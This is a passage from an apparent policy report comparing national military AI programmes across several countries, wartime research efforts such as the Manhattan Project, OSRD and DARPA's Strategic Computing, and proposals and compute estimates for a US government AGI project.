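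**Ukraine** uses Brave1, a state body founded in 2023, to connect the army with technology companies and pay for promising products. Companies can test new versions at the front and change them quickly. Several reports that Bego cites found that Ukrainian drones and AI routinely outperform Western ones. She warns against overstating how autonomous the drones are, because the AI mostly helps human pilots stay on a target and cope with jamming. The models are small and specialised, so Ukraine's success is weak evidence about the value of frontier AI.

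**South Korea** opened a defence AI centre within its Agency for Defense Development in 2024. A year later the government chose five teams of companies to compete in building national language models. The country has large manufacturers that sell to both civilian and military customers, so it is well placed to bring such models into its armed forces.

**India** has a Defence AI Council and has set aside 1 billion rupees a year, about $12 million, for military AI projects. Its Innovations for Defence Excellence programme supports start-ups whose products could replace imported equipment. Bego links India's recent efforts to its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, in which observers thought India's high-tech systems had performed poorly.

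The comparison below omits Japan, Russia and the Gulf states because there is too little firm evidence that they have state programmes linking advanced AI to military use. Japan subsidises domestic cloud computing, prioritises dual-use research and takes part in the Genesis Mission, but the link between its national models and its armed forces is unclear. Bego reports that Russia has become better at bringing start-ups into the military, although its AI spending remains low by world standards. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres, mainly for commercial customers. Any of these countries could have undisclosed programmes.

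| Country | Lead body | Money | Compute | Military user | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (start-ups) | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Up to 1 million GPU hours per company | Defence ministry, through suppliers such as Arondite | April to December 2026 |
| Britain (defence) | Defence ministry | £200 million for Taskforce RAID and Project Frontier, about £1.7 billion for targeting | No reliable figure | All services | Summer 2026 |
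| France | AMIAD | About €300 million a year | One classified supercomputer | Armed forces and related state bodies | 2024 (money), 2025 (compute) |
| European Union | European Commission | Roughly €8 billion for all defence research, 2021 to 2027 | 19 AI factories, mainly civilian | National armed forces | 2025 |
| Israel | Defence ministry's AI administration | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Armed forces and intelligence units | 2025 |
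| Ukraine | Brave1 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Front-line units | 2026 |
| South Korea | Agency for Defense Development | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Armed forces | 2024 |
| India | Defence AI Council | About $12 million a year | About 38,000 GPUs in a civilian scheme | Armed forces | 2022 (money), 2025 (compute) |

The sums are not directly comparable. Britain's £500 million covers medicine and chip software as well as defence, while AMIAD works only for the French defence ministry. India's figure covers one budget and leaves out AI in larger weapons programmes.

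### When a supplier's government cuts access

Ukraine's reliance on American suppliers became a problem in early 2025, when the Trump administration wanted Kyiv to sign an agreement on access to its minerals. According to Bego, the administration threatened to cut off Starlink, which carries much of the Ukrainian army's communications, and had the American company Maxar briefly disable Ukraine's access to satellite images. Ukraine had no equivalent services of its own.

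Maxar supplied these images through a US government programme, so a direct customer might have had more protection. Although the case concerns satellites, an army that uses an American language model through an American cloud faces a similar risk, because the US government could order the company to stop serving it. Several European governments worry about this and about the CLOUD Act, under which American investigators can make US companies hand over data stored abroad. In April 2026 the Dutch defence ministry announced that it would build its own cloud for state secrets.

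A developer's control over a model supplied to an army depends largely on where the model runs. Anthropic's witnesses told an American court that the company cannot shut down a model after delivering it to a national security system. A foreign army with a copy on its own servers would be similarly protected from a shutdown, though it might stop receiving updates and replacement chips. Developers of closed models may refuse to hand over their weights. Open-weight models avoid that difficulty, but many of them are Chinese, and an army would need to check such a model carefully for hidden behaviour.

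### The cost of a national model

Independence usually means paying more or accepting a worse product, which Bego calls the "sovereignty premium". Orders for the European satellite network OneWeb grew after the dispute over Starlink, even though Starlink's network was far more mature. The premium would be much higher for a frontier model.

The British programme provides far less computing power than a frontier model requires. A chip like those in Isambard-AI performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a large model, so a million GPU hours provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 0.4% of the 4 × 10²⁶ that Berg and Ho estimated for Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025. If the government had granted a single team all 67 million hours that start-ups requested, the team would have had about a quarter of the computing power for that model. To keep up with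 the next generation, the country would need a larger training run, as well as specialists whom American companies can pay more.

The case for national models is stronger if they do not have to match the frontier. A smaller model adapted to French military documents may summarise them as well as a much larger American one, and the army can keep using the smaller model during a dispute with Washington. Private investors can also share the cost. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, over four times AMIAD's planned yearly budget.

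A state that refuses all American models may leave its forces with weaker tools than an enemy's. Arondite's £3.1 million contract could be a cheaper way to guard against losing access to those models. If the company's software works as planned, the British military can use the best American model while it is available and switch to a domestic or open-weight one if access ends. The ministry would have to test the replacement before a crisis to make sure it can do the job.

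## How wartime research projects were organised

Politicians who want a national AI effort often compare it with the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). The bomb was one of many wartime research efforts. A civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), ran dozens of them, including the early atomic work, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). In the 1980s the Pentagon tried to speed up military AI through a programme called Strategic Computing.

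### From a British report to an American decision

German chemists split uranium atoms at the end of 1938, a process soon named fission, and physicists soon saw that a fission chain reaction might power a bomb. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Roosevelt appointed a small uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee made little progress, partly because nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that could explode. If a bomb needed tons of it, no aircraft could carry the weapon.

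In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, calculated that a small amount of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The British government formed the MAUD Committee to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb with about 25 pounds of the material would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, received the findings and locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD Committee, discovered this on a visit to the United States in August and began lobbying American physicists.

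By then Briggs worked for Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation. In June 1940 Bush had persuaded Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee, which took over the uranium work and became part of OSRD a year later. Its leaders disagreed about whether fission would matter in this war, so they asked physicists who were not deeply involved in the research for advice. The physicists recommended a much larger effort but expected it to take years. Briggs then asked to triple the spending, though it remained at a few hundred thousand dollars. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that the case for a bomb still rested on laboratory data alone, and Roosevelt told him to proceed. The crash programme began in earnest after the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, following two years of small, cautious research.

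### Five methods at once

The hardest problem was making enough explosive material. By May 1942 OSRD was funding five methods. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, porous barriers or powerful magnets. The other two turned uranium into plutonium, which can also explode, in reactors that slowed neutrons with graphite or heavy water.

Nobody could tell which of five methods for producing fissile material would work on an industrial scale. The leading scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five before any had been shown to work, and Bush suggested that the Army build them. This was bound to waste money, but they feared that Germany was also working on a bomb and that even a short delay could be disastrous. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. According to Gross and Sampat, this experimental reactor would have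 had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By mid-1943 the project had given up on centrifuges and on heavy water as its main route to plutonium.

The managers had backed several methods of enriching uranium in case some failed, but the remaining ones turned out to work best together. Engineers added a fourth method, thermal diffusion, in 1944. They eventually used it to enrich the uranium slightly, then passed the product through the porous barriers and finished the enrichment with the magnets.

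### The Army and its contractors

The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan District in August 1942. In September it gave command to Leslie Groves, an officer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction. Groves answered to a committee of a general, an admiral and Bush. OSRD transferred its atomic contracts to him on 1 May 1943, and he turned the research groups into "an engineering and production effort", in the words of a historian quoted by Gross and Sampat.

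Groves relied on large companies to build and run the plants. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Tennessee Eastman ran the plant that used magnets, and Union Carbide ran the one that used porous barriers. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos in New Mexico, where the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs.

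The companies contributed engineering judgement as well as labour. DuPont's engineers gave the first large reactor about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. When the reactor started in September 1944, a by-product of fission absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction stopped. DuPont filled the extra channels with uranium, and the reactor worked. Without those channels, the problem would have taken much longer to fix.

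Los Alamos also faced a crisis that summer, when its scientists found that reactor-made plutonium would start to react too early in the simple gun-like bomb they had planned. They abandoned that design and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Oppenheimer and Groves could do this quickly because they controlled the staff and did not have to renegotiate the goal with anyone.

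Groves also planned for delivery long before he had a bomb. The Army modified B-29 aircraft and trained a special unit to fly them. In March 1945 the project formed Project Alberta, a team of 51 soldiers, sailors and civilians, to complete the bombs' shape, test how they fell and assemble them on the Pacific island of Tinian. After a test explosion in New Mexico on 16 July, the Army Air Forces bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The two bombs killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians.

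### What the Manhattan Project cost

The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, or between $28 billion and $37 billion in 2025 money, depending on the price index. It employed almost 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Berg and Ho estimate that it took 0.4% of US output in its most expensive year. Output in 1944 was roughly $220 billion, so that share was about $900 million. In total, the project took less than 1% of US war spending.

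More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing fissile material, and less than 10% on developing and making the weapons. Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion and Hanford $390 million. Los Alamos, the most famous site, cost about $74 million, or 4% of the total. Most of the people on the project were construction workers and plant operators.

### Freedom from ordinary rules

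The War Production Board ranked military orders by priority, much as the Pentagon does under today's Defense Production Act. In September 1942 Groves won the right to use the top rating, AAA, whenever he needed it. AAA was too disruptive to use for everyday purchases, and he did not get the next-highest rating for those until July 1944. Despite his access to the top rating, copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury for the magnet coils at Oak Ridge.

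In the First War Powers Act of December 1941, Congress allowed the president to let agencies make and change contracts without following ordinary procurement law. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could choose a company without inviting bids and have it start work before anyone had finished the design. The act still banned contracts that paid a percentage of costs, because the contractor would earn more by spending more. The project therefore usually repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee.

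The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the government occupy land soon after it went to court and settle the price later. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, credits the Army with setting up whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, but does not mention the people who already lived there. About 1,000 families had to leave the Oak Ridge site, some with two weeks' notice.

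Congress voted most of the money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds he controlled, and the Army hid larger sums in its budget under vague headings such as "expediting production". In 1944 War Secretary Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush briefed seven congressional leaders, who helped get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues.

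Groves compartmentalised information so that people learned only what their jobs required. Many of the women who operated the controls at Oak Ridge's magnet plant did not know they were enriching uranium. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to make an exception inside Los Alamos, where scientists from different groups discussed the whole design. He argued that they could not solve its problems otherwise.

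### The price of secrecy

Restricting what each group knew created dangers and delays. Some Oak Ridge staff who handled uranium did not know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. After a visiting scientist noticed unsafe storage, Los Alamos sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the risk. The Navy had been developing thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, separately because Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the main project. Oppenheimer learned how far the Navy had come only in spring 1944, and Groves then had a thermal diffusion plant built within months.

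Secrecy also failed to keep the project's information from the Soviet Union. According to CSIS, the project's head of counterintelligence, Major John Lansdale, worked with the FBI to watch the sites and vet employees. But guards and compartments did not stop Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who all worked at Los Alamos, from passing on what they knew. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

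Few outsiders could question the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wasteful military spending, asked about the project's Hanford site, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. He then had less than four months to consider how to use the bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany was far from building one. The war with Japan remained a reason to continue, but Congress and the public could not debate the change of purpose because they did not know about it.

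Weak oversight also harmed people directly. Between April 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, without proper consent, to study how the body retained it. The research helped to set safety limits for workers, but the doctors could have asked the patients for their consent.

### How Bush's office spread the work

Unlike Groves, Bush kept most of his programmes in civilian hands and let many institutions run them. OSRD spent $536 million on research (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars) and had about 1,500 staff at its peak. It paid universities and companies to do the research instead of hiring scientists into government laboratories. The US government had funded very little outside research before then, except in agriculture. Many academics had been wary of public money because they feared losing their freedom.

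Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own sections, the armed forces or an ally. Civilian specialists worked out a plan with military officers, suggested a contractor and estimated the cost. A committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. The contractor often started work after receiving only a letter, weeks or months before signing a contract. Most contracts named a problem and a date for a final report but left the method to the researchers. The contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and Bush's staff extended them if the work went well.

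Companies still objected to OSRD's first patent terms, which let the government alone decide who would own an invention, and several refused to sign. If a radio manufacturer had spent ten years developing a better valve and finished it under an OSRD contract, the government could have licensed it to a rival and refused the manufacturer a licence. After long negotiations, OSRD offered a clause that let contractors patent their inventions and gave the government free use for defence. OSRD had wanted free use for all government purposes, but the companies refused. It kept the original terms for medicine, the atomic bomb and large new university laboratories, where it had usually paid for much of the equipment.

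Military officers attached to each division helped arrange tests and move devices into production. OSRD also sent scientists into war zones, because soldiers who tested a device alone sometimes misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. Cooperation suffered because the Naval Research Laboratory saw Bush's organisation as a competitor, his own divisions fought over projects, and the military officers changed posts too often.

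Penicillin shows how much a small programme could do. Medical research took less than 5% of OSRD's budget, according to NBER's *Crisis Innovation*. OSRD persuaded reluctant drug companies to grow penicillin from mould, shared technical information among them and organised trials, while other agencies helped to build the factories. Monthly production rose from 40 million units in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. A patient needed about a million units, so monthly output went from enough for about 40 people to enough for about 650,000. OSRD also funded a search for synthetic penicillin, which failed during the war. This parallel research may have discouraged companies from investing in mould-based factories, which a synthetic drug would have made worthless.

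### The Radiation Laboratory

OSRD's largest programme was radar, which locates ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. In autumn 1940 British scientists brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. This small device produced powerful microwaves, which let radar detect smaller objects with an antenna that fitted on an aircraft. Bush's organisation started a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that November, several months before it and MIT agreed on a contract. They named the laboratory the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose.

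The Radiation Laboratory began with about 20 scientists under the physicist Lee DuBridge and grew to nearly 4,000 staff. By January 1941 its scientists were testing a radar set on a roof at MIT, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The staff eventually worked on more than 100 radar systems, and the armed forces bought over $3 billion worth of radar during the war.

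The researchers had expected to hand working models to manufacturers for mass production. This proved much too simple, because few companies had made such equipment before and hundreds of subcontractors supplied the parts. Manufacturers began sending engineers to MIT to study each device and plan its production. They met often with the scientists and military officers to agree on designs, suppliers and schedules. Scientists also went to bases and the front to install sets, train operators and work out tactics.

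Gross and Sampat attribute the different structures of the radar and bomb programmes partly to differences between the problems. The basic science of radar already existed, and each version could improve on the last, so the laboratory did not need to pursue five rival methods. But radar was harder for the armed forces to adopt. A ship's captain had to learn to trust a screen and change how he fought, whereas a bomber crew could deliver an atomic bomb much like an ordinary one.

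### What the research office changed after the war

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) measured OSRD's long-term effect on American invention. They collected the records of 2,254 contracts with 461 organisations and matched the resulting patents to all US patents from 1930 to 1970. They then grouped the patents into clusters, one for each combination of county and field of technology, and calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They compared the later growth of clusters with larger and smaller shares, allowing for permanent differences between clusters and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

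These clusters were growing at similar rates before the war but diverged afterwards. A cluster with twice the OSRD share produced 20% more patents by 1960, relative to its level before the war, and 30% more by 1970. The most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 60% more by 1970 than clusters without OSRD patents, depending on the estimate. In Middlesex County, home to MIT, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 were more than ten times their earlier level.

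Neither direct follow-ups to OSRD inventions nor the companies that had held OSRD contracts explain most of this growth. The effect was similar in places with high and low postwar government funding. Gross and Sampat conclude that companies and inventors kept moving to places where others already worked on the same technology. They also found more new firms and jobs in related industries.

OSRD chose contractors to get the best results as quickly as possible, so some of the places where they worked might have grown anyway. The similar trends before 1940 make this less likely, as does OSRD's focus on immediate military needs rather than commercial promise. However, the gains came entirely from the 5% of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s. Some inventors may also have moved there from elsewhere, which would widen the gap between places without adding as much to the national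 total.

Senator Harley Kilgore had also complained during the war that OSRD favoured big business and a few universities and gave away patents that the public had paid for. Ten states received 90% of the money. Bush thought OSRD had to use the strongest institutions to move quickly. Later evidence supports Bush's view of what those institutions could achieve, but also Kilgore's warning that the benefits would stay concentrated.

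### Strategic Computing

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tried to make machines that could see, hear, speak and think. It planned to develop faster chips, new kinds of computers and AI software together, then combine them. DARPA had spent $1,000.4 million by 1993, excluding any secret funds, according to agency accounts that Roland and Shiman obtained for their history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and they never got all the records they asked for. They filled some gaps with interviews and papers that former staff had kept at home.

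Two officials shaped the programme and disagreed about how it should work. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund a broad base of research and see what became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted specific military products. Cooper's approach sold the programme to Washington, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Fear of Japan's own advanced computing project helped as well. Each of the armed services was to get one demonstration, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* explains:

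- **The Army's Autonomous Land Vehicle** was supposed to drive itself. DARPA cancelled it, although researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued with a related vehicle called NavLab.
- **The Air Force's Pilot's Associate** was supposed to advise a pilot in flight. It produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it too.
- **The Navy's battle management software** was supposed to help commanders plan. The Navy received two working systems for planning and analysis.

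The vehicle failed mainly because its computer vision software could not reliably turn millions of points in an image into a coherent picture of the road. DARPA also wanted a general-purpose "expert system", a program that would apply specialists' rules to many different problems, but researchers could not combine the necessary parts. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded the original goals. During the 1991 Gulf War, DART, a program added later to plan how to load and move supplies, reportedly repaid all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI.

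Roland and Shiman judge that the programme failed "for want of connection". Researchers waited for components that other teams never delivered, and some finished components went unused because DARPA had cancelled the product they were meant for. Turnover in DARPA's leadership and heavy budget cuts made this worse. The agency had seven directors between 1983 and 1993, including one acting director. In the late 1980s officials quietly replaced machine intelligence with high-performance computing as the programme's goal. Congress never demanded a full account of what had happened to the original promises.

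The deeper problem was that DARPA had set deadlines for inventions. Roland and Shiman contrast Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft, which had millions of parts that engineers already had or knew how to make. With enough money and good management, they could bring a late component back on schedule. In 1983 no one knew how to make a computer understand images from its camera, so a timetable for the Army's vehicle was a guess. The bomb's managers had also faced great uncertainty, but they could use physical theory to work out what each method had to produce, and they had several methods to choose from.

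The programme failed to meet its stated goal, but Roland and Shiman think it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. It helped university researchers get their own chips made and supported the development of computers with many processors working in parallel. Thinking Machines, one of the best-known makers of these computers, left the hardware business, perhaps because DARPA's support had shielded it from ordinary customers for too long. Parallel processing later became essential to training AI, though mostly on chips first developed for computer graphics.

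### The four efforts compared

The Radiation Laboratory was part of OSRD, so OSRD's total includes the laboratory's money. The sums are not adjusted for inflation, and a dollar bought several times as much in the 1940s as in the 1980s.

| | Manhattan Project | OSRD | Radiation Laboratory | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb, ideally before Germany had one | Weapons, equipment and medicines for the current war | Microwave radar that troops could use | Machine intelligence and three military demonstrations |
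| Starting knowledge | Fission understood, production methods unproven | Mostly established science | Basic radar and the British magnetron | Promising components, no known way to make machines see or reason well |
| Control | OSRD, then the Army under Groves | Civilian scientists under Bush | Physicists at MIT under DuBridge | DARPA managers, who changed often |
| Money | Nearly $2 billion | $536 million | $28 million for all OSRD radar research by April 1943, much more later | About $1 billion |
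| Legal powers | War powers over contracts and land, top priority for materials, a hidden budget | An executive order, flexible contracts and, from 1941, money from Congress | An OSRD contract that left patent decisions to the government | Ordinary peacetime contracts and budgets |
| Result | Two types of atomic bomb within three years of the Army taking charge | Radar, mass-produced penicillin and many other wartime advances | More than 100 radar systems | Better computers and useful software, but no general machine intelligence |

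## Whether a single crash programme for AI would work

No government has publicly started a single national project to build AGI, so the case for one rests on estimates, historical comparisons and predictions of how rivals would react. Such a project could probably train a much larger model than any one company can, but private spending in 2026 has reduced that advantage. It is far less certain that the project would produce AGI, or that China would let the United States build it without responding.

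### Three proposals

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to create and fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* reproduces the recommendation. According to MeriTalk, the government would sign multiyear contracts with companies, and the Pentagon would give AI development a "DX" rating. DX is the higher of the two priority ratings for orders under the Defense Production Act. A chip factory with a DX order for the AGI programme and a lower-rated order for missile electronics would have to fill the AGI order first.

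Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. It also did not say who would run the programme or own the finished model. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Tong that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He gave faster permits for data centres as a more ordinary example of what a partnership with companies might achieve.

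Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, while Congress spent trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join, and countries that gave up their own projects would share the peaceful benefits. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option. By late 2026 the companies had not merged, and the White House had set up a coordinating group instead of a laboratory.

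In a CSIS article on the Army and a second Manhattan Project, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen want a smaller role for the state, in which the Army would support AI companies without directing their research. Reservists and National Guard units would help build data centres and power plants, and teams of counterintelligence, signals intelligence and cyber specialists would help companies protect them. The Army would also train workers for the industry. Kwon is a senior Army planner, so he has an interest in finding the Army a role. But he and Jensen accept that AI relies on known mathematics and a large network of companies, not on secluded laboratories.

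### Security, speed and control

The risk of theft is the best argument for a state project. A rival that copies a model's weights gets the result of an enormous training run at almost none of the cost. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. He thinks adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and guarded data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson are wary of centralisation but agree that a single project could be easier to secure, because it gives attackers fewer targets.

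However, this is an argument for state protection, and the government could offer vetting, guards and intelligence warnings to several companies without merging them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that strict security could deter talented researchers from joining, and that extreme centralisation would make the project more vulnerable to a single attack. Strict security can also fail, as it did at Los Alamos, where Soviet spies got in despite the guards.

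A merged project could also be faster, because rival developers now split the country's chips and duplicate much of one another's work. But Hadshar and Davidson list bureaucracy and weaker innovation among the risks of merging. The Manhattan Project's managers had to fund five production methods because they could not tell which would work. Competing AI companies already try different approaches at their own expense, but a single laboratory would have to preserve that variety deliberately.

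Aschenbrenner's last argument is that a company's chief executive should not command superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he expects to become the most powerful military weapon. Gibbons is also concerned about individuals who can release powerful models. She compares their position with the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which makes most Americans uncomfortable and which some members of Congress want to limit. Moving control from a chief executive to a president would make it subject to elections and courts, but could still leave one person in charge.

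### How large a model a project could train

Berg and Ho made the most detailed public estimate in July 2025. They assumed ample money and political support, and asked how large a single training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027:

1. **Spending.** At Apollo's peak share of US output, 0.8%, the project would have about $244 billion a year, or $732 billion over three years.
2. **Chips.** Trends in Nvidia's sales already pointed to US spending of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware. If one project took over most of the country's AI chips, it would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Berg and Ho use as a yardstick.
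3. **Training operations.** Running those chips for 100 days gives around 3 × 10²⁹ operations. A separate calculation from the budget gives 1.2 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹.
4. **Comparison.** GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new model would use roughly 10,000 times as many. It would use 500 times as many as Grok 3, the largest run known at the time.
5. **Years gained.** The computing power behind the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. Starting from Grok 3 in early 2025, that trend reaches 2 × 10²⁹ in about four and a half years, in mid-2029. The project would get there almost two years earlier.

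For the budget calculation in the third step, Berg and Ho set aside 20% of the money for costs other than hardware. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar, and they expect this to improve by 30% a year. Three years of purchases therefore provide 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. The chips do useful work at 40% of their maximum speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles that speed. Multiplying these figures gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is closer to 6,000 times GPT-4's training compute than to 10,000 times. The difference matters little, because it equals less than five months of growth if training compute increases fourfold a year.

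In this estimate, pooling chips matters more than money. Putting the country's chips under one organisation would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five, equal to about a year of normal growth. The rest of the gain seems to come from giving one training run a much larger share of the chips than companies normally do. For 100 days, those chips would be unavailable to customers, other experiments and the Pentagon's own users.

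Electricity could be a bigger problem than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculate that 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. The project could get this from the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies planned to install in 2027, using priority orders to speed up construction. But their calculation assumes that chips running at 40% utilisation draw 40% of their full power. Such chips can still draw most of their full power, because they also use energy to move data and while waiting for other chips. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned capacity.

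### The estimate against private spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, almost as much as Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years. That investment is about 2.4% of US output, three times NASA's share at the height of Apollo. Even if only half of it is for AI, the companies are spending about 50% more on AI than the project would in an average year.

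Government money would therefore add less than it appeared to in 2025, and some of it would bid up the price of chips and power that companies also want. A project's main advantage would be pooling competitors' chips, which would be worth about a year. The government would have to persuade the companies to give up their chips or obtain a law that compels them. Congress has not yet approved even the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure, which is less than a fifth of the estimate's budget for one year.

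Berg and Ho also point out that very large training runs need preliminary experiments, which extra money cannot easily speed up. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more human effort than expected. A war over Taiwan might create the political will for a national project, but it would also threaten the supply of chips. Their estimate covers only the size of a training run. Nobody knows whether 2 × 10²⁹ operations would produce AGI, or whether a new method might achieve it with far fewer.

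### How well the wartime comparison fits

The Manhattan Project is a popular model because it applied brilliant science to an urgent national cause and succeeded. Gibbons thinks such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The historian Adam Tooze also rejected the comparison in an October 2026 Financial Times column. The comparison fits AI better in some respects than in others.

The bomb's builders had a definite goal and could test whether they had reached it, but AGI has no equivalent test. Supporters of an AGI project can reply that in one respect AI developers face less technical uncertainty than the bomb's builders did, because they already know how to build the next, larger model. This is the strength of Kwon and Jensen's point about known mathematics. But developers cannot predict exactly what a larger model will be able to do, so a project could meet every construction deadline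 and still miss its goal.

The atomic bomb and AI also differ in where the expertise came from. An October 2026 opinion article in Mint calls the two efforts "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. Officials understood less at first than this suggests, since the head of the uranium committee locked the crucial British findings in his safe, but the state did employ or fund the people who knew most. Tooze observes that AI grew out of private business, particularly search engines and advertising algorithms, after research spending had moved from the public sector to companies. A government that took over a frontier company today would depend on the company's staff to explain the technology.

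Private interests were also involved in the nuclear arms race, though. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on it between 1940 and 1996, much of it on contractors who tried to keep the government alarmed. An AGI project could create the same incentive, and its contractors would be some of the richest companies in the world before they received any public money.

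The Manhattan Project comparison works better when defenders apply it to shared research facilities. In *AI-for-Science*, Stewart and Maykish use the phrase "Manhattan Project for the AI Era" for a platform that would connect laboratories, supercomputers, datasets and companies, with the Energy Department in charge. The state owns much of what such a platform needs. However, their proposal resembles the existing Genesis Mission, not a single secret AGI laboratory.

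Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states could track these chips and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they have controlled nuclear material. This is plausible while frontier training needs thousands of chips that very few factories can make. But chips have many more civilian uses than enriched uranium, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer of them. Stolen model weights, unlike a stolen bomb, can also be copied any number of times. Gibbons also quotes two experts who point out that nothing in the nuclear field is comparable to the public release of a powerful general-purpose model.

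Secrecy would be harder than in 1943. A very large data centre is visible from space, uses as much electricity as a city and needs equipment from many suppliers. Katzke and Futerman think China would also notice changes in what AI researchers were doing. The government might still hide its methods and protect the weights, which would be more useful than hiding the building. Aschenbrenner does not want to copy the wartime secrecy completely. He thinks Congress should know about the project and suggests that the Senate confirm its top officials.

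The Manhattan Project had an obvious end point, although the arms race continued after it. Tooze notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that it was the hydrogen bomb, in the 1950s, that threatened humanity as a whole. An AI project might never reach even a temporary end, because a rival could release a better model months later. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would be a finish line, since a lead of only a few months could decide a war. That assumption makes racing look sensible, but it also makes the race more dangerous.

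### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

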